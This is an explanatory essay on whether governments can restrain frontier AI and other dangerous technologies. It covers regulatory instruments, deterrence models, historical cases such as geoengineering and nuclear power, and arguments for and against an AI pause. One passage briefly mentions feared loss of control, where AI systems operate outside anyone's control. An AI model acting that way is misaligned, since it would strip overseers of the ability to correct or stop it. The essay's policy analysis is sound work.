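# Can state regulation and enforcement restrain the development of dangerous frontier technologies?

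## What states can do about a dangerous technology, and what counts as restraint

Governments control dangerous technologies by deciding who may work on them, with what money and materials, and what those people may publish or sell. Over the past century they have applied such controls to nuclear reactors, medicines, embryo research, cryptography and many kinds of weapon. People now disagree about whether similar controls could slow frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. Some think they could. Others think states cannot hold the technology back because it is too useful and too many people want it. A third group thinks states could do it, but that the lost benefits and freedom would outweigh the danger.

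Restraint, in the broad sense, means that a technology arrives later, in a lesser form or not at all because someone held it back. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on technologies that people could have built but did not, uses the word only for a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely and treats delay as something less. The broad sense is more useful for judging laws, since a law that delays a technology by ten years has achieved something even if the technology eventually arrives.

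*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) uses an economic model to explain what can be gained by delaying a technology. People learn about a technology both by using more of it and by waiting. Using more of it is risky because they cannot undo it, and waiting delays the benefits. Holding back today keeps open the option of stopping later if people learn in the meantime that the technology is too dangerous, but waiting is worthwhile only if it teaches them something. The paper calls the 2023 open letter for a pause on giant AI experiments premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had done no significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal.

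### The instruments

From mild to severe, the main instruments are these:

- Funding conditions attach limits to public money. In October 2014 the US government suspended new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous.
- Disclosure duties leave the work free but oblige people to report on it. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to assess their risks and report serious incidents.
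- Licensing forbids an activity unless a regulator has approved it beforehand. In Britain nobody may do research on human embryos without a licence from the fertility regulator.
- Product approval applies the same idea to a sale. A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has judged it safe and effective.
- Export controls forbid people to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad without permission. In 2022 the United States began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.
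- Secrecy orders forbid an inventor to publish.
- Travel limits keep people with sensitive knowledge at home. The Soviet Union refused exit visas to scientists who had worked on state secrets.
- Criminal law punishes the act itself. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced the biophysicist He Jiankui to three years in prison over the experiments that produced the first gene-edited babies.

The order is only rough, because a regulator can end a project by refusing a licence, while a court may let an offender off with a small fine. Criminal law also backs most of the milder instruments, since running a reactor or shipping a controlled chip without a licence is an offence.

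Secrecy orders are probably the least familiar tool. The section of US patent law headed *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* requires the Commissioner of Patents to keep an invention secret when the head of an interested agency thinks that publishing it might harm national security. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, a table of Patent Office figures, lists 6,471 orders in force at the end of fiscal 2024. The office imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 45 in fiscal 2020. These figures don't measure how much work stopped, because an order against publishing an invention does not by itself stop anyone from building it.

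### Development or deployment, organisations or individuals

Development is the creation of a technology, and deployment is its release or use. A rule may restrict one without restricting the other. Drug approval requirements can block a drug's sale, but by then chemists have made the molecule and know how to make it again. Restricting deployment is enough for many products, since the harm comes from mass use. It is not enough when the technology is dangerous in its maker's hands or when others can easily copy it.

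A developer can use an AI model inside the company without offering it to anyone else, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, calls internal deployment. A rule that covers only public release would not apply to it. Training a model also takes far more equipment than running one. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training requires 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, while use requires only a single cluster of a few chips. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt, concludes that governments would find it much easier to restrict training than use. That conclusion depends only on the ratio of chips, so a reader can accept it without sharing the institute's fears. Barnett adds that future methods might make the distinction between training and use less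 clear.

States must also choose whom to bind. An organisation has premises that inspectors can visit, and money, suppliers and a reputation that it can lose. This is one reason laws on frontier AI target scarce inputs and a few large firms. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that this approach keeps the burden narrow and away from ordinary users. But a fine falls on shareholders, who may not have chosen to take the risk, and when a laboratory is closed, its staff leave with what they know.

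Rules on individuals target the knowledge itself, but they are more intrusive, and people can emigrate. Barnett considers tracking AI researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work, but notes that this would be less effective if researchers moved to states that refused to cooperate. However, the number of people who can advance the frontier is still fairly small, so a government that recruited many of them into a secret programme might struggle to hide their absence.

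### Abandonment, delay, displacement and no effect

A rule against a technology can have four outcomes. Abandonment means that the work stops and nobody takes it up again. Edward Teller's plan for a ten-gigaton nuclear bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, never got past the design stage. Delay means that the technology arrives, but later. Displacement means that the restricted work continues in another country, under another funder or in secret. After the US government limited federal money for embryonic stem cell research in 2001, for example, California's voters approved a three-billion-dollar fund of their own. Finally, a rule may have no effect, either because people ignore it or because nobody was about to do what it forbids. These outcomes can combine. For example, a team that moves abroad may also be delayed by two years.

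The delay caused by a rule is the date the technology arrived minus the date it would have arrived without the rule. Suppose a state bans a technology in 2030 and it appears in 2040. If it would otherwise have appeared in 2032, the ban delayed it by eight years; if in 2039, by only one. If it would not have appeared until 2045, but the ban drew rivals' attention to the idea, the delay is minus five years.

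Historians cannot observe when a technology would have arrived without a rule restricting it. They have to estimate that date, for example from a country that had no such rule or from forecasts made before the rule came in, and either method can mislead. A country without the rule may have developed the technology sooner because it had better laboratories. Even when the dates are clear, the cause of a delay may not be. Electric cars held a large share of the American market around 1900 and then almost vanished for most of the century. One explanation is that buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. Another is that batteries could not compete with the petrol engine until very recently, in which case nobody held the electric car back.

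A technology can also be delayed without a law. For centuries investors in England avoided mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

The historical record of restraint is biased in both directions. Technologies that nobody built leave few records, so a count of known cases probably misses some. But a list of cancelled projects also includes those dropped because they were disappointing or expensive. In the early 1990s DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to applied computing. That could look like restraint, but it may only have been a change of priorities.

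### Deterrence

Several of the instruments work mainly through deterrence, that is, by preventing an act through the expected penalty. The standard account comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from any other use of their time. Let Y be the gain from the offence, including what Becker called psychic income (for a scientist, perhaps fame or the satisfaction of curiosity). Let p be the chance of conviction and f the punishment, expressed in money. The expected value of the offence is then

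p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where U is the value that the person places on an outcome. For someone who cares only about the average result, this comes down to Y − pf. The chance of being caught times the severity of the punishment has to outweigh the gain, or at least the part of it that lawful work would not also bring. With a one-in-ten chance of conviction, a fine of $1 million counts as $100,000. A team that expects to make $5 million from a forbidden experiment will go ahead, and at that rate of detection only a fine above $50 million would stop it.

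Research on ordinary crime points against the formula's result that doubling f, the punishment, deters as much as doubling p, the chance of being caught. Doubling f is cheaper, since it needs no more inspectors, but the certainty of being caught deters far more than the punishment does, according to *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Department of Justice. Lengthening sentences that are already long adds little. Nagin's *Deterrence* narrows the claim further, attributing the deterrent effect to the certainty of apprehension rather than the severity of what follows.

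It is unclear how far this applies to laboratories and companies. Part of NIJ's explanation is that offenders know little about the penalties for particular crimes. A company with a legal department knows the penalties it faces, so their severity may deter it more than it would deter a burglar.

Enforcement also costs money, and Becker set out to find the level that minimises the total loss from offences, policing and punishment. Some offences still happen at that level. This approach suits theft, where the harm grows with the number of thefts, but it fits badly where a single success is enough to release a pathogen or make a dangerous design public. In those cases, the important quantity is the chance that anyone at all goes ahead.

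Suppose n teams could carry out a forbidden project, and the law deters each one independently with probability 0.95. The probability that it deters all of them is 0.95^n, so the probability that at least one proceeds is 1 − 0.95^n. That is about 23% for five teams, just over 50% for 14, and over 99% for 100. To reduce the risk from 100 teams to about 23%, the state would have to deter each one with a probability of about 0.997.

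This can happen even if the teams are neither greedy nor reckless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, derived the same formula for agents who all want the common good but make independent errors in judging whether a project would serve it. The most optimistic agent's judgment determines whether the project goes ahead. In one of their examples, the project is clearly harmful, but with only four agents the chance that at least one undertakes it is about one half.

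Real teams are not independent. One prosecution may frighten all of them because they read the same news, and one export ban may stop all of them if they buy from the same supplier. Suppose each team is deterred with probability 0.95. If 100 teams always acted together, the chance that at least one proceeds would be 5%, instead of 99% if they were independent. With five teams, links between them could raise that chance only slightly, from 23% under independence to at most 25% (five times 5%).

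Rivalry lowers the 0.95 probability that a team holds back. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a game-theory paper on a pause between the United States and China, points out that a state that holds back alone is exposed to foreign progress. Merely suspecting that a rival will go ahead therefore makes holding back less attractive to everyone. The simple formula also ignores time. If five teams face the same decision afresh every year, they make 50 decisions in ten years, and the risk that at least one goes ahead rises to 92%. But a team that starts may still fail, or the police may stop it halfway.

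### How developers build frontier AI

Few teams can develop frontier AI. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI named OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta as probably the five developers with the most computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. All five together probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power, so others held a great many chips.

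Developers first collect and clean an enormous amount of text, images and other data. They then train a model on it for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and afterwards refine it with smaller sets of examples and with rewards for good answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The sites are hard to overlook, since in November 2026 the largest could draw about 1,000 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), while the city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Better algorithms also make AI more capable, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial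 Superintelligence* (2025) warns that if only computing power or only algorithms are limited, AI can still improve through the other.

A finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, that costs almost nothing to copy. Barnett notes that the weights of the top open models come to about one terabyte, which would fit on a portable drive. Anyone may download these weights, and their developers cannot recall them. Even when a model stays on its owner's servers, others can copy some of its ability through distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's answers. Researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy from, so it spreads existing abilities but does not advance the frontier.

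The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts the harms people fear from AI into three groups. The first is malicious use, such as fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. The second is malfunctions, which range from fabricated information to loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The third is systemic risks, such as lost jobs and weakened human judgement, which come from wide use even when every system works as intended. Fraud and cyberattacks are well documented, while the case for loss of control rests largely on laboratory studies, modelling and theory. Barnett would extend restraint to systems that are themselves harmless but could speed up AI research, because their successors might be dangerous.

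## The case that states can restrain dangerous technologies

People who think states can restrain a dangerous technology argue that such restraint has happened far more often than most people realise, and without a world government. They seldom say that it would be easy.

### Technologies that nobody built

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, collects cases in which people delayed, dropped or never built a promising technology. The list had about 160 candidates, though many still needed proper investigation and the scores for the strength of each restraint were subjective. Maas's Verfassungsblog essay describes some of them, including nuclear-powered aircraft, an early Soviet computer network called OGAS, radiological weapons known as "death dust", and Project Westford, an American scheme to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to secure radio communications.

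People at the time often thought such technologies were inevitable, and Maas thinks the way people remember history encourages the same belief today. People remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed to stop them, but they rarely hear about designs that were never built. When they do come across an abandoned project, they tend to assume that it would never have worked, because the state would have raced to build it if it had any chance of success.

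Maas accepts that some projects ended because they looked unworkable or too expensive. Others ended because officials were fighting each other or the government was unstable, and a few seem to have ended because officials worried about the risks, their treaty commitments or public opinion. If that is right, lawyers can use more than treaties to restrain a technology. They could, for example, try to change how policymakers see it or steer investment in the hardware it needs. Maas suggests that neural networks, the basis of today's AI, may have arrived decades late because early money and attention went to a rival approach.

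The forgotten cases are a good reason to raise one's estimate of how often restraint happens, but nobody knows by how much. A list of successes also cannot give a success rate without a count of the failures. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advanced AI Governance*, a later review by Maas, includes some failures. Early plans for international control of atomic energy and of aviation failed, and American export controls on powerful computers struggled to keep pace with the hardware.

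Maas is also cautious about the prospects for restraining AI. States and companies have found it easier to drop a technology when its development was long and uncertain and yielded nothing profitable along the way, when a single institution owned the project, or when the public disliked it. These conditions look weaker or are missing for AI. AI also lacks many of the features that helped states agree to ban certain weapons. Maas therefore treats restraint as a backup strategy and does not claim that history offers a reliable plan for it.

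### Whether the work would move abroad

Jeffrey Heninger, who has written case studies for AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, thinks a ban in one country sends the work to another less often than people assume. Most innovation in an industry comes from one or a few cities. Such a cluster needs educated people, capital, the rule of law and some prospect of profit, and it is hard to build and maintain. If regulators destroy it, Heninger argues, it does not usually re-form in another country, and countries that flout international rules seldom attract inventors.

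Copying a technology is much easier than inventing it, because the designs and skills already exist and everyone can see its uses. Heninger concludes that governments can prevent an invention much more easily than they can prevent its spread. By Heninger's count, about ten countries have nuclear weapons, but only the United States and France developed them independently.

Heninger also cites covid vaccines and Bell Labs as evidence. During the pandemic, Russia and China relaxed some of their rules and approved vaccines before Western countries did. In Heninger's account, these vaccines were less effective because the best medical research was still in the West. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, invented the transistor and the Unix operating system. Its research community fragmented after the government broke up the monopoly in the 1980s, and Heninger thinks it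 plausible that some later inventions never happened as a result.

Neither example is very strong. Relaxing the rules for a year or two could hardly have created a new centre of medical research, so the vaccines show little about where research would go under a lasting ban. The break-up of the telephone monopoly did not forbid anyone's research, and Heninger cannot name the inventions it prevented. The argument faces a further difficulty with AI because China already has its own cluster, so a ban in the United States alone would not require anyone to build one from nothing.

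Heninger also rejects the idea that stopping AI would require a global police state or leave the world poor and stagnant. Heninger's model is nuclear power, which regulation made uneconomic in the United States while other industries kept growing. Heninger concedes that AI researchers can work remotely and that software is easy to send. But training needs a lot of expensive equipment from a few suppliers, and Heninger expects that in a long pause algorithmic progress would slow as money and talent moved to other fields. Most of the historical pauses lasted about 50 years, and Heninger thinks they are useful evidence about a century-long pause but much weaker evidence about a thousand-year one.

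### Economic pressure and social norms

The economic forces behind technology may also be weaker than people suppose. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of a mould on bacteria in 1928. Bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone, and nobody was trying to hold penicillin back, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

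Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, also lists valuable technologies that people appear to have slowed because of worries about safety or ethics. For instance, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have largely avoided genetic engineering of humans without any explicit agreement, even though it might have made them more competitive. Grace takes this as evidence that coordination does not always need a treaty, because people may avoid something to escape the stigma.

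Grace adds that if an AI system would probably kill everyone, including its makers, they have no more incentive to build it than to build a useless machine. They might still build it by mistake, or because the rewards would come long before the harm, so much depends on whether they would recognise the danger in time. Grace also criticises the habit of dismissing any delay as worthless because it cannot last forever.

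The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage replied to Grace that the essay groups together different measures, such as cutting investment in computing power, moving researchers to safety work and limiting deployment, and that not all of them count as slowing AI. The complaint is fair, because the success of one measure is not evidence that another would work.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on Heninger's studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It concludes that laws work best when social norms support them. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of the regulator would risk its standing among doctors and perhaps its survival. In Becker's formula for deterrence, these risks make the punishment f much larger than the fine.

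Regulators also have reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful but give them little credit for approving something useful. Challenge trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first covid challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines based on ordinary trials.

Scientists have the most influence while their field is young, because it is small and policymakers defer to it. AI Impacts doubts that researchers could now make AI taboo, because so many have built careers on it.

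Limits on deployment can slow development too. Products usually become cheaper to make as manufacturers produce more of them. Suppose each doubling of total output cuts the cost per unit by 20%. If opposition keeps output at a quarter of what it would have been, the industry misses two doublings, and each unit costs about 1.56 times (1/0.8²) what it otherwise would. The higher price then reduces demand further. AI Impacts is unsure how far this applies to AI, because developers might build dangerous systems with little deployment.

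The lessons might not carry over for two other reasons. Inspectors can easily recognise a nuclear plant under construction, but they may struggle to tell a data centre that is training an AI model from one that is updating a search engine. And the danger from most earlier technologies grew with the number of plants or products, whereas a single AI system might threaten the whole world. In that case, AI Impacts says, even a regime as successful as nuclear regulation would not be good enough.

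### Geoengineering

Heninger's geoengineering study is about stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the Earth by putting particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the global benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Side effects, such as weaker solar power and possibly smaller harvests, might cost up to another $100 billion a year. Even with the lowest benefit and the highest costs, the benefit would be about nine times the cost, yet no country has tried it.

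Opposition to geoengineering first limited publishing. Scientists proposed the idea in the 1970s but regarded it as taboo for decades, and before 2006 they published only one or two papers a year on it. Then the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 a year.

The resistance continued at the next stage, outdoor experiments. Between 2010 and early 2023, researchers tried twice to conduct an outdoor experiment on aerosol injection, and neither experiment happened. SCoPEx would have been the first experiment to inject particles into the stratosphere, but it never took place. The notes in *SAI Stratospheric Aerosol Injection* quote the project's lead scientist as saying that the planners intended to begin with outdoor tests that released no particles.

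Governments restrained geoengineering mainly by not funding it, without a general ban on research. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, and they wrote the UN climate panel's reports, which did not recommend experiments. Public funders seem to have followed that advice and rarely paid for the research. When someone proposed an experiment, environmental groups campaigned against it, with indigenous groups where possible, and persuaded advisory committees and governments not to let it proceed. Large countries then declined to use a technology whose risks nobody had measured outdoors.

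It is less clear how great the temptation was. Heninger considers the risks much smaller than those of letting warming continue, but Lazard, Bissett and Dyke (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warn of new ecological and security threats. Hack, McNeill and colleagues (2025), in *Engineering and logistical concerns add practical limitations to stratospheric aerosol injection strategies*, question how well such schemes would work in practice. The benefits would also be spread across the world, so no single government turned down a trillion dollars a year. AI Impacts estimates that a large country acting alone would gain on the order of $10 billion a year, while a coastal city could protect itself for the same money or less by building levees.

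American states began to pass bans only recently, and few proposals have become law. The Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026) reports more than 130 proposed state bans since 2023. The federation's *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* (2026) reports that legislators in 29 states introduced 70 such bills in the latest session and only one became law. Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida now have bans. The federation, which wants regulated research to continue, blames the bills largely on the "chemtrails" conspiracy theory that aircraft secretly spray chemicals on the public.

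Florida's penalties for weather modification are severe. The state used to license the practice and treated unlicensed work as a misdemeanour. The new offence is a felony punishable by up to five years in prison and a $100,000 fine, according to the Florida Senate's *2025 Summary of Legislation Passed* (2025), although aircraft operators and controllers face a fine of no more than $5,000. Each infraction counts separately, according to Florida Politics' *‘This bill is crazy’*. Public airports must also report any aircraft carrying weather modification equipment, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida cracks down on ‘cloud seeding’ under new weather modification ban*.

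The federation says nobody was doing this kind of work in Florida. If so, the ban had no immediate effect, though it could still deter later experiments. The ban also covers cloud seeding, an established technique for producing rain. When a company tested cloud seeding in Alaska in the summer of 2026, the local borough chose to require permits instead of banning it.

Meanwhile, the older and more effective resistance is weakening. Geoengineering Monitor, which campaigns against the technology, lists about €127 million in new funding for 2025, including €62 million from ARIA, a British government research agency, and €50 million for Stardust, a private company. *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting* (Hiar, 2026) quotes a former UN official who says policymakers are privately becoming more open to the idea. If outdoor experiments follow, geoengineering will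 have been delayed rather than abandoned.

### How long governments could still restrain AI

Even if states have often restrained technologies, they may not be able to restrain AI for much longer. Barnett argues that governments can still do it, but that "the window may be closing", so major governments might no longer have the means to stop further frontier development if they came to see it as an unacceptable risk.

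Barnett lists 15 developments that could take those means away, and rates five as almost impossible for governments to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible. The first group includes continued algorithmic progress and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, because nobody could prove to other states that every copy was gone. The spread of chips to places that governments cannot track is difficult to reverse, as is society's growing dependence on AI. Lobbying by AI companies and states' refusal to accept inspections are reversible. The five that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse are all technical, so a later change of political will might come too late.

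According to Barnett, there is no clear point of no return, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or can tell before training what a model will be able to do. Barnett therefore recommends acting early with measures that cost relatively little, such as tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated and requiring developers to report what their models can do. These measures would not halt AI development, so a government could adopt them before deciding whether to slow it. But the ratings are Barnett's own judgements, and the same uncertainty means that nobody can be sure there is still time to act.

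### What stopped the technologies on these lists

The lists are better evidence that technologies often fail to arrive than that states can stop them. Maas's essay has 11 entries for projects that somebody abandoned or chose not to pursue, counting French hovertrains and nuclear-powered aircraft separately. Maas credits treaties or worries about risk for three of them: a group of exotic American weapons systems, Vietnam-era weather control programmes, and nuclear-powered aircraft. Maas also cites cost for the aircraft, but for no other entry. Conflicts of interest within the French state elite ended the hovertrains. For the other seven, Maas records that the work stopped or slowed but not why. Lack of demand may explain several of these cases, though Maas never mentions it. For example, it is hard to think of a target that would have required Teller's ten-gigaton bomb.

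In nearly all 11 cases, the state was the developer, the main funder or the only likely customer. A government that cancels its own project does not have to catch anyone or win a lawsuit. None of the cases clearly shows a state forbidding a private company to continue. Maas also lists six causes of long delays, only one of which is deliberate government policy, such as Japan's 250-year ban on firearms.

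AI Impacts offers better evidence of what regulation can do. Law played a large part in two of its three case studies. Safety rules and national bans held back nuclear power, and ethics boards with legal authority blocked challenge trials. But *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists 11 other "plausible cases" that AI Impacts had not investigated. One is airships, which may simply have lost out to aeroplanes. For others, including fracking and genetically modified crops, AI Impacts notes that the restraint applied only in some countries.

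That leaves few cases of states holding back a profitable private technology everywhere. Human genetic engineering may be the best example, but it is unclear how much money anyone could have made from it. AI Impacts considers this kind of uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt its own case studies, because a technology can be worth trillions to the world even if its developers would gain little from it. AI Impacts expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering.

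## The case that states cannot hold back a technology this useful

The money to be made from AI is one reason to doubt that states can restrain it. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei puts the sum at trillions of dollars a year and calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". Amodei has a stake in this because he runs Anthropic, a leading AI developer, but some people outside the industry have come to similar conclusions.

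### Koonin's three constraints

One of them is the physicist Steven Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy. In *Regulating AI Development*, a working paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, Koonin (2026) argues that no single country can control which more capable AI systems are developed. He does not object to rules on how people use AI in hiring, lending, medicine or policing, which governments already make and can enforce at home.

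In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues nearly the opposite, that training is easier to restrict than use. The two have different tasks in mind. A regulator can find a bank or hospital that uses AI badly, but it could hardly find everyone who runs a dangerous model on a few chips.

Koonin's first constraint is verification. Nuclear weapons require large plants and special materials, which satellites, seismic stations and air samples can reveal, so the International Atomic Energy Agency has something to inspect. Even so, Iraq, North Korea and Libya evaded the agency for a time. Biological weapons are harder to detect but leave some traces. For example, companies that make DNA to order can flag a dangerous sequence, and a government that plans to release a pathogen may vaccinate its own people first. Koonin argues that AI leaves no such traces. A data centre that trains a language model differs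 only in degree from one that forecasts the weather, anyone can rent the chips, and researchers have published the main methods.

Koonin's example is a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained on rented machines. Outsiders probably could not tell that training run from weather forecasting, but a model of that size is not necessarily at the frontier. Koonin writes that a determined actor needs only a credit card and a cloud account, but only a few companies can afford to build a leading system. The verification problem is therefore a strong objection to any plan to prevent everyone from having any capable model, but a weaker one to limits on the largest training runs, although how well governments could detect those runs is an empirical question. Algorithmic progress strengthens Koonin's case because it gradually allows smaller, less conspicuous sites to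 produce models with a given ability.

The second constraint is self-interest. Koonin argues that states sign agreements and then defect when they see what they must give up. Climate agreements have fallen far short of their aims because the costs of cutting emissions fall immediately on identifiable groups at home, while the benefits come later and also go to countries that did nothing. A state that limited AI would give up military and intelligence advantages as well as economic growth. Limits would also bind unevenly, because democracies with independent courts and open research would comply openly, while closed authoritarian states could cheat.

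Koonin's rule that states comply when they lose little by it and defect when they would lose a lot is close to a truism unless someone defines "little" in advance. What a state loses by defecting can also change. Koonin accepts that nonproliferation efforts slowed the spread of nuclear weapons where the United States and its allies put sustained pressure on particular states. It is much harder to see who could put that kind of pressure on the United States or China.

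The third constraint is that too many people benefit from AI. Most countries gave up nuclear weapons without their citizens noticing much loss, but giving up AI development would mean forgoing better cancer diagnosis, faster drug discovery, higher crop yields and better weather forecasts. Oncologists, farmers, teachers and programmers would be among those opposing restraint, and Koonin doubts that any government could resist them for long.

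So far, American public opinion does not fit this prediction well. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, another Hoover working paper from the same month, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) cites a poll in which two-thirds of Americans were concerned about the rapid development of AI and 76% thought it needed regulation. He also reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 data centre projects, worth $156 billion, in 2025. Koonin replies that such opposition is mostly about energy and how people use AI, not about whether the United States should stay at the frontier. But developers train models in data centres, so a campaign against noise or electricity bills can slow development even if the campaigners don't intend it to. On the other hand, people can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without giving anything up, and a company that loses one site may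 build on another.

### Koonin's alternative

Koonin would require developers working in the United States to record what their models can do, how they performed in safety tests and what went wrong, and to show these records in confidence to a government body. That body could demand fixes, as a bank examiner can, but developers would not need its approval before a release. The government would also spend money to protect infrastructure from AI-enabled attacks and keep model weights secure.

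Koonin treats American leadership at the frontier as a goal in itself. If capable AI is coming anyway, it is better for the leading developers to answer to courts and voters, and a rule that slows only Western developers lets others take the lead. International agreements would cover a few narrow dangers, such as AI-designed biological weapons and AI attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons. Koonin also wants public funding for interpretability research, which aims to determine what a model has learned and how it will behave.

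Parts of this programme run into the same problems as the rules Koonin rejects. If nobody outside a data centre can tell what kind of model it is training, nobody can tell whether a state is training one to design pathogens. Koonin answers that the case for a ban is stronger where the benefits are small and the harm is severe. That makes states more willing to comply, but it does not help anyone check whether they do. Koonin hopes interpretability will make oversight easier, but it can only help inspectors understand a model they already have access to. The transparency rules look more workable, though Koonin warns that they could become empty paperwork. Koonin also argues that a developer could escape strict supervision by moving abroad or publishing its models. Lighter rules would give it less reason to do either.

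### The claim that nobody can steer technology

Koonin thinks governments can still influence who develops AI and under what conditions. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) say governments have much less influence. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. (Matthew Barnett is not the Barnett of *The Closing Window*.) They believe humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides, because each invention depends on earlier ones and economic incentives drive development.

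Their main evidence is that inventors often have the same idea at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran jet engines in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They estimate that enough computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and the company trained it in 2022. They add that societies with no contact, such as the Aztecs and the Spanish, arrived at similar farming methods, cities and bureaucracies.

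Historians have compiled long lists of discoveries and inventions made independently by more than one person. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* mentions a 1922 list of 150 cases and a 1961 list of 261. But a list of cases does not give a rate, and the measured rates are low. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy describes Hill and Stein's study of an archive to which researchers submit almost every protein structure they work out. They found that separate teams had been working on closely related proteins in 2.9% of cases. Clancy tentatively estimates a rate of 2–3% for scientific discoveries in general, and perhaps an 8% chance that someone will reinvent a given invention within the next decade.

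Those figures probably understate how replaceable inventors are, because people stop looking for something once a rival has published it. But inventions do not always follow quickly once they become possible. The writer Brian Potter, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, says the science behind the maser, the forerunner of the laser, was in place for decades before Charles Townes put it together. Potter suspects that such waits are common. The slow start on penicillin is similar.

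Even if simultaneous invention were the norm, it would only show that no single inventor is essential. Nobody had forbidden Hall, Héroult, Whittle or von Ohain to work, so their success is weak evidence about how a ban on all of them would have worked. It does count against a ban in one country, because Germany would still have had the jet engine if Britain had stopped Whittle.

Barnett and colleagues narrow their claim to account for technologies that governments have restrained. They argue that states cannot hold back a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage and has no substitute. Their examples are nuclear weapons, the printing press, the industrial machinery that Britain tried to stop people exporting in the early 19th century, and the encryption software that the United States tried to restrict in the 1990s. Regulators could hold back nuclear power, they say, because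 coal, gas and oil did the same job for about the same price. They admit that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but reply that clones would take decades or centuries to give a country an advantage, so a single generation of restraint is little evidence against their claim.

They also concede that governments may be able to delay such a technology or regulate its use. Their argument is therefore against permanent abandonment and is compatible with a law that delays more advanced AI by ten or twenty years.

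In *Technocalvinism*, a point-by-point reply, Luke Drago objects that nothing could prove the theory wrong. The theory's supporters can say that any technology people build had a decisive advantage, and that any technology nobody builds had none or will be built later. The objection is mostly fair, though someone could apply the "quick and overwhelming" test in advance, and there is a stronger case that AI passes it than that cloning does.

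Drago's counterexample is the wheel, which the Aztecs put on toys but never used for transport, even though handcarts would have saved a great deal of labour. Nobody had banned carts, so the example shows that a society can overlook something useful, not that a government can suppress something its citizens want.

Renewable energy is a better example, because governments subsidised it when it could not compete with fossil fuels, and now it can. Drago wants investors and researchers to give similar support to AI that assists workers instead of replacing them, and to narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. If narrow systems could deliver most of what people want from general AI, they would be a substitute for it, and by Mechanize's own reasoning general AI would be easier to restrain. Nobody knows whether narrow systems could do this, and Drago admits that the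 approach may fail. Both sides also have a commercial interest, since Drago's company builds AI of the kind he recommends and Mechanize's essay ends with a job advertisement.

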